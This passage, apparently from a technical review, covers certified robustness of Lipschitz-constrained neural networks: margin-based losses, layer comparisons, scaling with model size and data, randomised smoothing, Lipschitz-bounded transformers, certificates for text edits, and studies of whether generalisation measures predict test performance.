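GloRo, which Leino and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds an extra class that scores highest when the network has no certificate at radius r for an input. The extra class's score is the runner-up's score plus the most that an attack of size r could narrow the gap between the top two classes, which is √2·L·r in the simplest case. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to the enlarged set of classes, so a correct prediction still has a high loss if its margin is too small.

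Hu and colleagues introduced efficient margin maximisation (EMMA) in their 2023 work on LiResNet. EMMA gives each wrong class an offset equal to the smaller of the correct class's current lead over that class and the most that an attack of size r could reduce that lead. Capping the offset at the current lead keeps training from requiring a radius far larger than the model can achieve for a given input.

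The table compares these losses on the earlier three-class example, where the scores are 2.1, 1.5 and 0.2 and the first class is correct. It uses L = 1, r = 1 and t = 1, so the full offset is 1.41. The last two columns give the slope of the loss with respect to each wrong class's score, with the offsets held fixed.

| Loss | Scores entering the softmax | Loss | Slope, second class | Slope, third class |
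|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.1, 1.5, 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 2.1, 2.91, 1.61 | 1.35 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| GloRo | 2.1, 1.5, 0.2 and 2.91 | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| EMMA | 2.1, 2.1, 1.61 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

GloRo mainly penalises the runner-up's score, because the extra class's score depends on it, while EMMA penalises the score of every wrong class. The difference can matter when a dataset has a thousand classes and the runner-up for an image keeps changing during training.

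According to Prach and Lampert, the loss also moves the weight matrices of AOL layers towards orthogonality during training, without a separate penalty. These layers shrink the scores more when the columns of a weight matrix are far from orthogonal, and smaller scores make a low loss harder to reach.

### Logit annealing

In 2022, Singla and colleagues added a term called certificate regularisation to cross-entropy. It subtracts γ times the margin whenever the margin is positive. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, object that this keeps widening margins that are already wide. A 1-Lipschitz network has limited capacity, they argue, and should spend it on images with narrow margins. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the offset loss by a factor that shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident:

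loss = −t · (1 − p_y)^β · log p_y.

Setting β = 0 gives the offset loss. The default values are t = 0.75, u = 2 and β = 5. For a 1-Lipschitz network, an offset of 2 corresponds to a radius of 1.41, ten times the smallest benchmark radius.

One of their objections to certificate regularisation is that its gradient becomes infinite as the correct class's probability approaches 1. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probability, but the slope with respect to the margin is a constant γ. The regularisation term does still dominate for confident predictions, because the cross-entropy gradient vanishes for them.

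Their theoretical argument is weaker evidence of a limit on margins than their measurements. They prove that the average ramp loss on the training set is at least the network's error rate minus terms that depend on its capacity and the sample size. This lower bound never exceeds the error rate, so a network that misclassifies 20% of images and has very large margins on the rest could satisfy it. In their measurements, no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when they increased γ.

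They compared the losses on LipConvNet, a standard small architecture made of orthogonal convolutions, using CIFAR-100 and the same layers each time.

| Loss | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.5 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 14.4 |
| With certificate regularisation | 48.4 | 34.7 | 23.6 | 15.4 |
| Logit annealing | 48.6 | 35.4 | 24.5 | 16.1 |

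Logit annealing raised certified accuracy at each radius by one to two points over cross-entropy and by about half as much over certificate regularisation, with clean accuracy unchanged. In a separate measurement on CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularisation produced the most uneven radii, with a variance of 0.100 compared with 0.080 for logit annealing, which is consistent with the objection that it widens margins that are already wide.

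Whether the annealing factor produces the gain is less clear. Lai and colleagues tested β = 1, 3, 5 and 7, and certified accuracy at the two smaller radii varied by less than half a percentage point. At 108/255 it fell steadily, from 17.2% at β = 1 to 16.1% at β = 7. They did not test β = 0, which would show how much the offset and temperature achieve without annealing.

The two-input example suggests why β matters so little. With two classes and the default settings, annealing raises the slope at margin 0.1 from 0.93 to 1.29 and lowers it at margin 1.0 from 0.79 to 0.75, a moderate shift towards the narrow margin. The effect is large only at wider margins, such as margin 2, where the slope falls from 0.50 to 0.07, and no measured margin exceeded 2.

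### When one attack must change many pixels

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, which changes how wide the margins need to be. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained a Lipschitz-constrained version of DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network. They say one benefit of the constraint is control over the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, citing Béthune and colleagues.

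In a 1-Lipschitz network, a perturbation of length ε moves the vector of all the pixels' scores by at most ε. An attack on several pixels has to divide this movement among them, with the squares of the amounts adding up to at most ε². If every pixel has a certified radius of ρ on its own, the attack can change the predictions of at most (ε/ρ)² pixels. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.001, that is 10,000 pixels, about 1% of a 1,024 × 1,024 image. A radius of 0.001 would be useless in a classifier, but in segmentation it limits the attack to a small part of the image, so segmentation networks can stay closer to the accurate end of the curve.

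On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, certified pixel accuracy was 81.8% at ε = 0.1 and 77.3% at ε = 0.17. On photographs of pets, the gap between the certificates and the strongest attacks widened as ε grew. Massena and colleagues attribute this partly to the trade-off between accuracy and the robustness needed for certificates at larger radii.

### Separating the loss from tuning and architecture

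In Béthune and colleagues' table, changing only the temperature raised certified robust accuracy at 36/255 from 30.8% to 44.6%. New losses usually gain one or two points, so a poorly chosen temperature for the baseline could account for the entire gain. Lai and colleagues chose their settings from four temperatures, six offsets and four values of β, using LipConvNet on CIFAR-100, the same architecture and dataset as the comparison above. A fair test would tune plain cross-entropy just as thoroughly. Because of a coding oversight, their later LipConvNet experiments also used an offset of 2√2 instead of the 2 that the search selected.

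Experiments on larger networks combine changes to the loss with other changes. Lai and colleagues used logit annealing and EMMA together when training BRONet, so those results do not isolate the effect of either loss. On ImageNet, they started from LiResNet and added their changes one at a time. Logit annealing raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%, and two changes to the architecture then raised it to 37.6%. The loss accounts for more than half of this improvement, but they added the changes in only one order, and its share might differ in another.

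The direction of logit annealing's effect also varies. In the medium-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10, adding it raised accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%, which looks like a move along the trade-off curve towards accuracy. With LiResNet and four million extra generated images, the same loss lowered accuracy by 0.3 points and raised certified accuracy at the same radius by 1.1 points.

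Comparisons between published networks are even harder to interpret. Lai and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 results with nearly equal certified accuracy at 36/255, 64.0% for a large AOL network and 64.4% for a network of convex potential layers. The AOL network has lower clean accuracy (71.6% against 78.5%) but much higher certified accuracy at 108/255 (49.0% against 33.0%). Both the layers and the training recipes differ, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the AOL layers or the offset loss caused the difference. Béthune and colleagues recommend training each method at many loss settings and comparing the whole curves, because a single run gives only one point on a method's curve.

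## Training experiments that vary architecture, size and data

Changing the loss trades accuracy against certified robustness, while better layers, more parameters and more training images can improve both.

### Where certified accuracy stands

LipNeXt, a 2026 design that shifts features instead of using convolutions, has the highest published figures for Lipschitz-constrained image classifiers at the smallest benchmark radius. The table compares it with BRONet and a 2022 network of AOL layers. "Generated" means the training set also included images from a diffusion model. The percentages come from Hu and colleagues, who measured the LipNeXt results and took the others from earlier papers.

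| Training data | Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
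| CIFAR-10, generated | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| ImageNet, generated | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

Much of LipNeXt's lead at the smallest radius comes from its size. With about as many parameters as BRONet, it leads on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6 points at radius 36/255 but by 3.4 points at 108/255. On ImageNet, BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a point of a LipNeXt model that has 23 times as many parameters but was trained without them.

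The AOL network certifies more images at 108/255 than any LipNeXt trained without generated data, but its accuracy is 13 points lower than the larger LipNeXt's. It certifies 68% of its correct predictions at that radius, compared with 51% for the larger LipNeXt. Training a single network with a high temperature similarly lowers its accuracy and increases the share of correct predictions it certifies. Hu and colleagues call AOL the only exception to LipNeXt's lead, but their table also lists a large SLL network with 47.1% certified accuracy at this radius.

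At radius 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt reaches 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. The previous figures were 18.8% and 14.2%, from a LiResNet with about one-fortieth of the parameters. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, with a maximum training radius of 1.5 times the test radius. Training for radius 1 instead of a smaller radius lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%.

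Hu and colleagues also changed parts of LipNeXt one at a time on CIFAR-10. Removing the shift, which lets the network compare neighbouring positions, lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every feature instead of a quarter of them lowered it to 67.4%, possibly because no feature then stays at its original position. Replacing the activation with MaxMin reduced accuracy by only half a point, and omitting the reset to exactly orthogonal matrices after each epoch reduced it by 0.9 points.

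### Comparing the layers under equal conditions

Published results for a layer also depend on network size, training time and loss. To isolate the effect of the layer, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, put seven kinds of layer into the same convolutional architecture, with MaxMin activations and the same offset loss. The seven are AOL, Cayley, CPL, SLL, SOC, BCOP and LOT. BCOP builds an orthogonal convolution from several small orthogonal matrices, and LOT orthogonalises a convolution's matrices in frequency space with an iterative formula.

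They tested four network sizes, from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, with training budgets of 2, 10 and 24 hours on one GPU. Within each budget, every network trained for the same time, because fixing the number of epochs would have favoured slow layers. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay and chose the one that certified the most validation images at radius 36/255. The table gives certified accuracy at that radius after 24 hours, in per cent, for the best size of each layer. Tiny ImageNet has small images in 200 classes, and Imagenette has larger images in ten.

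| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

No layer performs best everywhere, and the best and worst differ by about four to seven points on each dataset. With the same loss and training time, CPL scores 3.7 points higher than AOL on CIFAR-10. This difference does not show up in the published figures for large AOL and CPL networks, which are nearly equal.

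The layers differ much more in how much computation they need. SOC computes five convolutions per layer during training and twelve after training, and its training epochs took about three times as long as those of an ordinary convolutional network. CPL computes two and was only slightly slower than the ordinary network. BCOP, Cayley and LOT took much longer to train because they orthogonalise large sets of matrices at every step, and the largest LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. After training, AOL and BCOP run as fast as ordinary convolutions because their weights no longer change.

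Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, SOC when plenty of computation is available, and AOL or BCOP when predictions must be fast. Layers with a built-in shortcut (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did best, followed by layers that start training close to the identity (AOL and LOT). The experiments showed no sign that weak results came from layers shrinking the gradients along with their input. Completing fewer epochs did not make slow layers do worse either, since SOC and LOT are both slow and were among the best.

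The medium-sized networks usually beat the large ones, which completed fewer epochs in the same 24 hours. The comparison therefore ranks the layers for a fixed training time, and the ranking could change with more time. Lai and colleagues trained networks of 59 to 83 million parameters on CIFAR-10 plus generated images, using seven constraints, and all seven gave between 76.4% and 78.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. This spread of about two points is much smaller than the difference of nearly eight points made by adding generated images to BRONet's training set.

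### What width and depth buy

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of network size at radius 1, using 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The number of parameters grows with the square of a network's width (the number of features at each position) but in proportion to its depth (the number of blocks).

| Change | Certified accuracy at radius 1, in per cent |
|---|---|
| Width 1,024 → 1,456 → 2,048 → 2,896 → 4,096 (depth 32) | 22.9 → 24.5 → 26.2 → 28.2 → 30.0 |
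| Depth 8 → 16 → 32 → 64 → 128 (width 2,048) | 22.4 → 24.7 → 26.2 → 26.9 → 26.8 |

Each step in the table roughly doubles the number of parameters. Extra width added 1.6 to 2.0 points at every step, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth added 2.3 points at first but nothing by the last step. With the total fixed at one billion parameters, 32 blocks did best, but networks with 8 to 128 blocks were all within 1.4 points of the best score.

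These gains depend on having enough images. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues report that certified accuracy kept falling as they enlarged the network further. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which the wide margins a network learns around its training images do not carry over to new images. Adding generated images reversed the trend, and the 512-million-parameter network then beat the 256-million one at every radius.

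Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, deliberately produced robust overfitting. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, using an offset large enough to encourage a certified radius of 1. A fully connected network of AOL layers certified nearly all its training images at that radius but did much worse on test images at every radius. The network therefore has enough capacity to fit the 50,000 training images, and poor generalisation limits its test performance.

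They also trained a single architecture to either 93.2% accuracy with no certificates at 36/255, or 76.8% accuracy with 61.7% certified, by changing one parameter of the loss. The loss divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. At t = 0, widening all the margins together does not lower the loss, so training does not favour certificates. At t = 0.1, widening them does lower the loss. The constraint on the layers did not prevent high accuracy, but no setting gave both high accuracy and large certificates.

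### What more data buys

Prach and Lampert trained networks on fractions of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller fractions so that every run took the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. More computation on the same images helped much less, and the gains soon flattened. With long training, a fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, although convolutions have a large advantage in ordinary image classification.

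The rule cannot hold forever, since certified accuracy cannot pass 100%, and on MNIST the curve had already flattened near the top. Generated images also add less than the rule predicts. Prach and Lampert cite a 1-Lipschitz network that reached 78.1% with one million generated images. The same LiResNet design reaches 69.8% without them, so the gain was about 8 points. Under the rule, the 4.4 doublings from 50,000 images to just over a million would add 22. Prach and Lampert suggest that the lower quality of generated images may be part of the reason. In their own runs, the gains also shrank when they added data without enlarging the network.

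One possible reason for the logarithmic growth is that a classifier does better on a test image when a similar training image is nearby. In CIFAR-10, the typical distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows, at the rate expected for data with about 28 dimensions. At that rate, doubling the training set shortens the distance by only about 2.4%, and bringing it down to 1 would take about 10³¹ images.

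### Why robust classifiers need more images

Training can fail to find an accurate and robust classifier even when one exists. Prach and Lampert proved this with a constructed example in which each input has many large coordinates, each +1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of the large coordinates, and the sign of the tiny coordinate matches the label.

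A classifier can be accurate by using only the sign of the tiny coordinate, but an attacker can erase that coordinate with a tiny perturbation. A robust classifier has to learn the rule that labels combinations of the large coordinates, and applying that rule gives the correct label every time, even under attack. But the rule is arbitrary, so the labels of combinations missing from the training set can't be predicted better than chance. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large coordinates, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so accuracy under attack averages less than 51% for any learning algorithm.

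The theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, which don't follow an arbitrary rule, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same structure in CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most, then trained networks on images that kept only some of the 3,072 directions. The table gives test results in per cent.

| Directions kept | Share of the variation | Accuracy, ordinary network | Certified at 36/255, 1-Lipschitz network |
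|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 94 | 62 |
| First 512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| First 16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| All but the first 512 | 2 | 85 | 9 |
| First 16, and all beyond 512 | 74 | 86 | 35 |

An ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy from directions that hold only 2% of the variation and are too faint for people to rely on. These directions are nearly useless to a 1-Lipschitz network, whose certified accuracy on them is close to the 10% it would get by always naming the same class. The strongest 16 directions are large enough for certificates, and networks can use them to fit the training images, but those networks generalise poorly. A robust classifier has to rely on the directions in between. This is evidence that much of the accuracy that robust networks lose on CIFAR-10 is due to the data, because an ordinary network can use features that a small perturbation can erase.

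### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can be applied to any network, and predicts the class the network outputs most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. It doesn't constrain the network's layers, but its certificate is also a Lipschitz bound. Let p be the probability that the network assigns a given class to a noisy copy of the input, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Ψ⁻¹ the function that converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Brau and colleagues explain that Ψ⁻¹(p) is a (1/σ)-Lipschitz function of the input, however irregular the network is.

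Suppose a network assigns a class to every input on one side of a flat boundary and to none on the other. If an input lies inside the boundary at distance a, adding noise leaves it on the same side with probability Ψ(a/σ). Applying Ψ⁻¹ to this probability gives a/σ, which changes by 1/σ per unit of movement toward or away from the boundary, the fastest rate any network can produce.

The transformed probability of the top class can fall at this rate while the runner-up's rises at the same rate, so the lead closes at a rate of at most 2/σ. If the two probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

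(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, this is 0.125 · (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32.

We can only estimate the probabilities by running the network on many noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with high confidence, usually 99.9%. The number of copies also limits the radius. If 100 copies all get the same class, we can be 99.9% confident only that its probability is above 93%, which gives a radius of 0.375 at σ = 0.25. If 100,000 copies all get the same class, the radius is 0.95. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

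A Lipschitz certificate needs one pass through the network and holds with certainty if the computed bound is correct. Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate of 0.1% rules out randomised smoothing where security is critical. They also note that smoothing takes so much computation that most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so small differences between smoothed classifiers are weak evidence that one is better.

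Smoothing has the advantage in accuracy because it can use any network, including the strongest existing ones. According to Prach and colleagues, it reaches state-of-the-art robustness when a separate model first removes the noise from each noisy copy of an image. Smoothing also gained more from extra data in Prach and Lampert's experiments, where the smoothed classifier kept improving with more generated images after the gains of fixed-size 1-Lipschitz networks had begun to shrink. They used noise with σ = 1/8, for which an image counts as robust at radius 36/255 if the network classifies at least about 87% of its noisy copies correctly. They computed robustness from 1,000 copies per image without a confidence correction, so the smoothing results are estimates, not certificates.

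### Accuracy under attack after adversarial training

Adversarial training produces the highest robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, but these are measured with attacks rather than proved. Brau and colleagues cite Bartoldson and colleagues' result of 74% accuracy under attack for a network trained on 300 million generated images. This figure is not directly comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7%, because the two use different norms and radii.

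Bartoldson and colleagues measured perturbations in the maximum norm, where the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than twelve times 36/255, the smallest benchmark radius for Euclidean certificates. A certificate at that radius covers a change of 36/255 to a single value, which exceeds the maximum-norm limit. Robustness on one benchmark therefore does not imply robustness on the other.

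The temperature experiments in the previous section allow a fairer comparison because they measured accuracy under attack and certified accuracy with the same norm and radius. Accuracy under attack was 2.5 to 22 points higher.

Adversarial training also has diminishing returns. The 74% result took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated that getting close to the limit of about 90% would take around 10³⁰, a billion times as many.

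### Transformers with an enforced bound

Certified image classifiers have mostly been convolutional, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified the transformer so that it has one, and kept a bound on it throughout training. They removed layer normalisation, divided the attention scores by the number of features instead of its square root, and replaced the shortcut x + block(x) with a weighted average,

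((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x),

where N is the number of layers. If every block is 1-Lipschitz, so is this average, whereas the ordinary shortcut could double the constant at each layer.

After every training step, they also reduced any singular value of a weight matrix that exceeded a chosen limit. They tried spectral normalisation, which scales down the whole matrix, and soft and hard caps, which mainly shrink the singular values that are too large. The table shows how well networks with 145 million parameters predicted the next token of internet text. The bounds use the root-mean-square size of the largest change to any token, so they cannot be compared with the Euclidean constants of image networks.

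| Limit on weight norms | Method | Proven Lipschitz bound | Accuracy, in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spectral normalisation | 10 | 21.2 |
| 8 | Hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8 |
| 8 | Soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 |
| 8 | Spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2 |
| 16 | Spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 |
| None (standard design) | None | None | 39.4 |

The network with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ matched the standard design only after training on four times as much text, and its bound is far too large to certify anything. The network with a bound of 10 lost almost half the standard design's accuracy.

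The bounds grow so fast because the factors from successive weight matrices multiply. With a weight limit of 8, the two matrices of a feed-forward block can amplify a change in the input about 57-fold, after allowing for the activation function. In a 12-layer network, the weighted average reduces this to about 5.6-fold per layer, which still compounds to about a billion. The bound for attention also grows with the size of its inputs, which each earlier layer can increase, and this accounts for most of the remaining orders of magnitude.

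The true Lipschitz constants are probably much smaller than the bounds. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the network with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard design. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the network operates far from the worst case. The modified transformer trained stably with limits on its weights but diverged without them.

Smaller networks lost much less performance when held to a low Lipschitz bound. A transformer with a bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may be poorly tuned. On CIFAR-10, they compared two small fully connected networks, both with about 45% accuracy. The one with a bound of 15.2 lost accuracy more slowly under attack than the one with a bound of 7,618.8.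 Across 2,400 training runs, Muon, an optimiser that gives every weight update a known spectral norm, reached lower losses at lower bounds than the more common AdamW.

### Certificates for edited text

An attacker usually changes text by editing it, so Euclidean distance is a poor way to limit the changes. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For example, "cat" is at distance 1 from "cart" and distance 2 from "carts".

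In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) derived Lipschitz constants of convolutional text classifiers with respect to Levenshtein distance and used them to train 1-Lipschitz classifiers. As with images, one pass through the network gives a certificate, which here is a number of edits within which the prediction cannot change. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles on four topics, certified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. Their method was about 10,000 times as fast as existing ones.

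These certificates are still weak. The four topics are equally common, so a classifier that always predicts the same topic would have a certified accuracy of 25% at any edit distance, which is higher than the trained classifier's at two edits.

*CERT-ED* (2024) certifies the predictions of a smoothed text classifier against any mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions. It proves that the worst attack uses only substitutions, so the number of substitutions the classifier can withstand is also the certified limit on all edits combined.

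## Measurements of trained networks: does low sensitivity go with better generalisation?

The margin bounds in the section on generalisation link a network's sensitivity to its performance on new data, but they are too large to guarantee anything about a typical network. Networks with a lower Lipschitz constant, or smaller weight norms relative to their margins, could still tend to have smaller generalisation gaps, as the bounds suggest. Researchers have tested this by measuring thousands of trained networks and by adding a constraint to see whether test accuracy rises.

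### Bracketing the Lipschitz constant

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded the Lipschitz constants of ordinary networks from below and above. The lower bound is the steepest slope of the scores at any training example, and the upper bound is the product of the layers' norms.

The two estimates for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, differed by about 40 orders of magnitude after training on ImageNet. The upper estimate was already around 10²⁷ before training. According to Kuang and colleagues, the product bound in earlier work on smaller networks was too large by factors of about 100 to more than 10²⁰.

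Khromov and Singh argue that the lower estimate is much closer to the true value. In a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, the lower estimate was 135.8 and the upper 389.1, and the steepest slope found in a search over a million points was 144.2. The steepest slopes were at the decision boundary, which runs close to the training points. For an 18-layer network on ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes and blended them into a million new inputs. The slopes at these inputs were less than twice those at the real images.

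The toy search covered the whole input region, but the ImageNet search stayed near the data, so it may have missed steeper slopes elsewhere. Missing them matters little for generalisation, because new data come from the same region as the training data. A certificate, however, needs an upper bound, because missing a single steep spot could make the certified radius too large. Finding the lower estimate on every ImageNet training image would take almost as much computation as training the network, so Khromov and Singh used 200,000 images.

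For a vision transformer they could compute only the lower estimate, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The same is true of standard language models, which they leave to future work. The modified language models in the previous section do have proven bounds, but the bounds for the most accurate ones are far too large to be informative.

### Training time, width and label noise

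The Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network grows during training. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with 256 and 65,536 neurons per layer on MNIST1D, a small set of one-dimensional signals. The lower estimate of the constant grew 63-fold in the narrow network and 40-fold in the wide one, and the upper estimate grew 66-fold and 10-fold respectively. Cross-entropy promotes this growth, but the squared loss gave a similar increase. They proved an upper limit on the constant that rises in proportion to the step size, the number of steps and the largest gradient. Clipping the gradients can therefore slow the growth that the limit allows, but it doesn't stop it.

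This growth need not affect performance on new data. In the MNIST network of Béthune and colleagues, mentioned earlier, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold with no change in accuracy. A bound based on the product of the norms would have become worse unless the margins grew as fast as that product.

Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. The test loss rose to a peak near the width at which the network could just fit all its training images, then fell again as the networks grew wider, a pattern called double descent. Both estimates of the Lipschitz constant rose and fell with the test loss. A network with barely enough parameters may have to bend sharply to pass through every training point, while a wider one can fit the same points smoothly. But width changed in every comparison, so it could have caused both trends without the constant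 affecting the loss.

A low Lipschitz constant can also mean that a network has learned very little. When Khromov and Singh replaced a growing share of CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the constant first rose, because the network had to fit an increasingly irregular pattern, then fell once there was too much noise to memorise. If labels are completely random, the best prediction is the same for every input, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 0.

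### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of whether such measures predict the generalisation gap, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven training settings with three values each. They stopped training when cross-entropy reached 0.01, so nearly all the networks fitted their training images and differed mainly in test accuracy. With repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the study covered more than 10,000 networks and over 40 measures.

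A useful measure should be larger for the network with the larger generalisation gap. Kendall's τ compares every pair of networks and subtracts the share ranked wrongly from the share ranked correctly, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is chance and −1 is a perfect reversal. A measure can get a high τ by tracking one influential setting, such as depth. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ among networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings to get Ψ. In their networks, a measure that tracked depth perfectly but was otherwise random would get a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of 0.11.

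The table compares three of their measures. The spectral measure comes from the margin bound by Bartlett and colleagues. The path norm multiplies the weights along each route from input to output, squares each product, adds up the squares and takes the square root of the total. Sharpness is the inverse of the largest change to the weights, relative to their size, that keeps training error at or below 10%.

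| Setting that differs | Spectral measure | Path norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.26 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | −0.76 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | −0.67 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Depth | −0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | −0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Width | −0.24 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Average of the seven (Ψ) | −0.43 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| All pairs (τ) | −0.54 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

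The spectral measure ranked only about 23% of pairs correctly, so it would have done better with its sign reversed. Much of this is due to depth, because deeper networks in this study had smaller gaps, but a product of norms usually grows with each added layer. Increasing dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also reduced the gap and raised the norms. Jiang and colleagues tried removing or replacing terms of the spectral measure, but it still did not predict the gap.

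Sharpness, which did best, describes how the training loss responds to the weights, while the spectral measure concerns how the scores respond to the input. Input sensitivity could still matter, because the spectral measure uses the product of norms, which may be many orders of magnitude above the true Lipschitz constant.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that averages can hide consistent failures. It tested 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks, grouped by the single setting that differed within each pair. Every measure had at least one setting change for which it always predicted the wrong direction for the generalisation gap, whatever the random seed. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width remained after the paper discarded those in which the difference in the gap was within random noise, so correlations with width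 that include the noisy pairs are weak evidence.

On average, the spectral measures did badly in this study too, and the path norm did fairly well. The two studies' results for the learning rate appear to conflict. Dziugaite and colleagues found that norm-based measures predicted its effect better than other measures, whereas in the table above the spectral measure predicted the opposite of the actual effect and the path norm was close to chance. Most networks in the earlier study used dropout and those in the later study did not, which might explain the difference.

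### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that generalisation bounds can grow with the number of training images, n, even though they contain a factor of 1/√n that should make them shrink. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes, using one image per step, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Each tenfold increase in n reduced the test error by about 63%, but the product of the spectral norms grew roughly tenfold, and the bounds by Bartlett and colleagues and by Neyshabur and colleagues grew almost fivefold.

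With batches of one image, a larger training set can also mean more training steps, which may partly explain why the norms grew. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, but Nagarajan and Kolter found the same problem in many other settings.

They argue that the fault lies in uniform convergence, the technique behind most of these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training and test error for every function in a class at once. They prove that for some linear classifiers and neural networks such a bound cannot be much below 1, even if the class contains only the functions that training produces. A simplified version of their linear example shows why.

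1. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to the label (+1 or −1) times 0.032, and a million small random coordinates whose squares add up to about 2.
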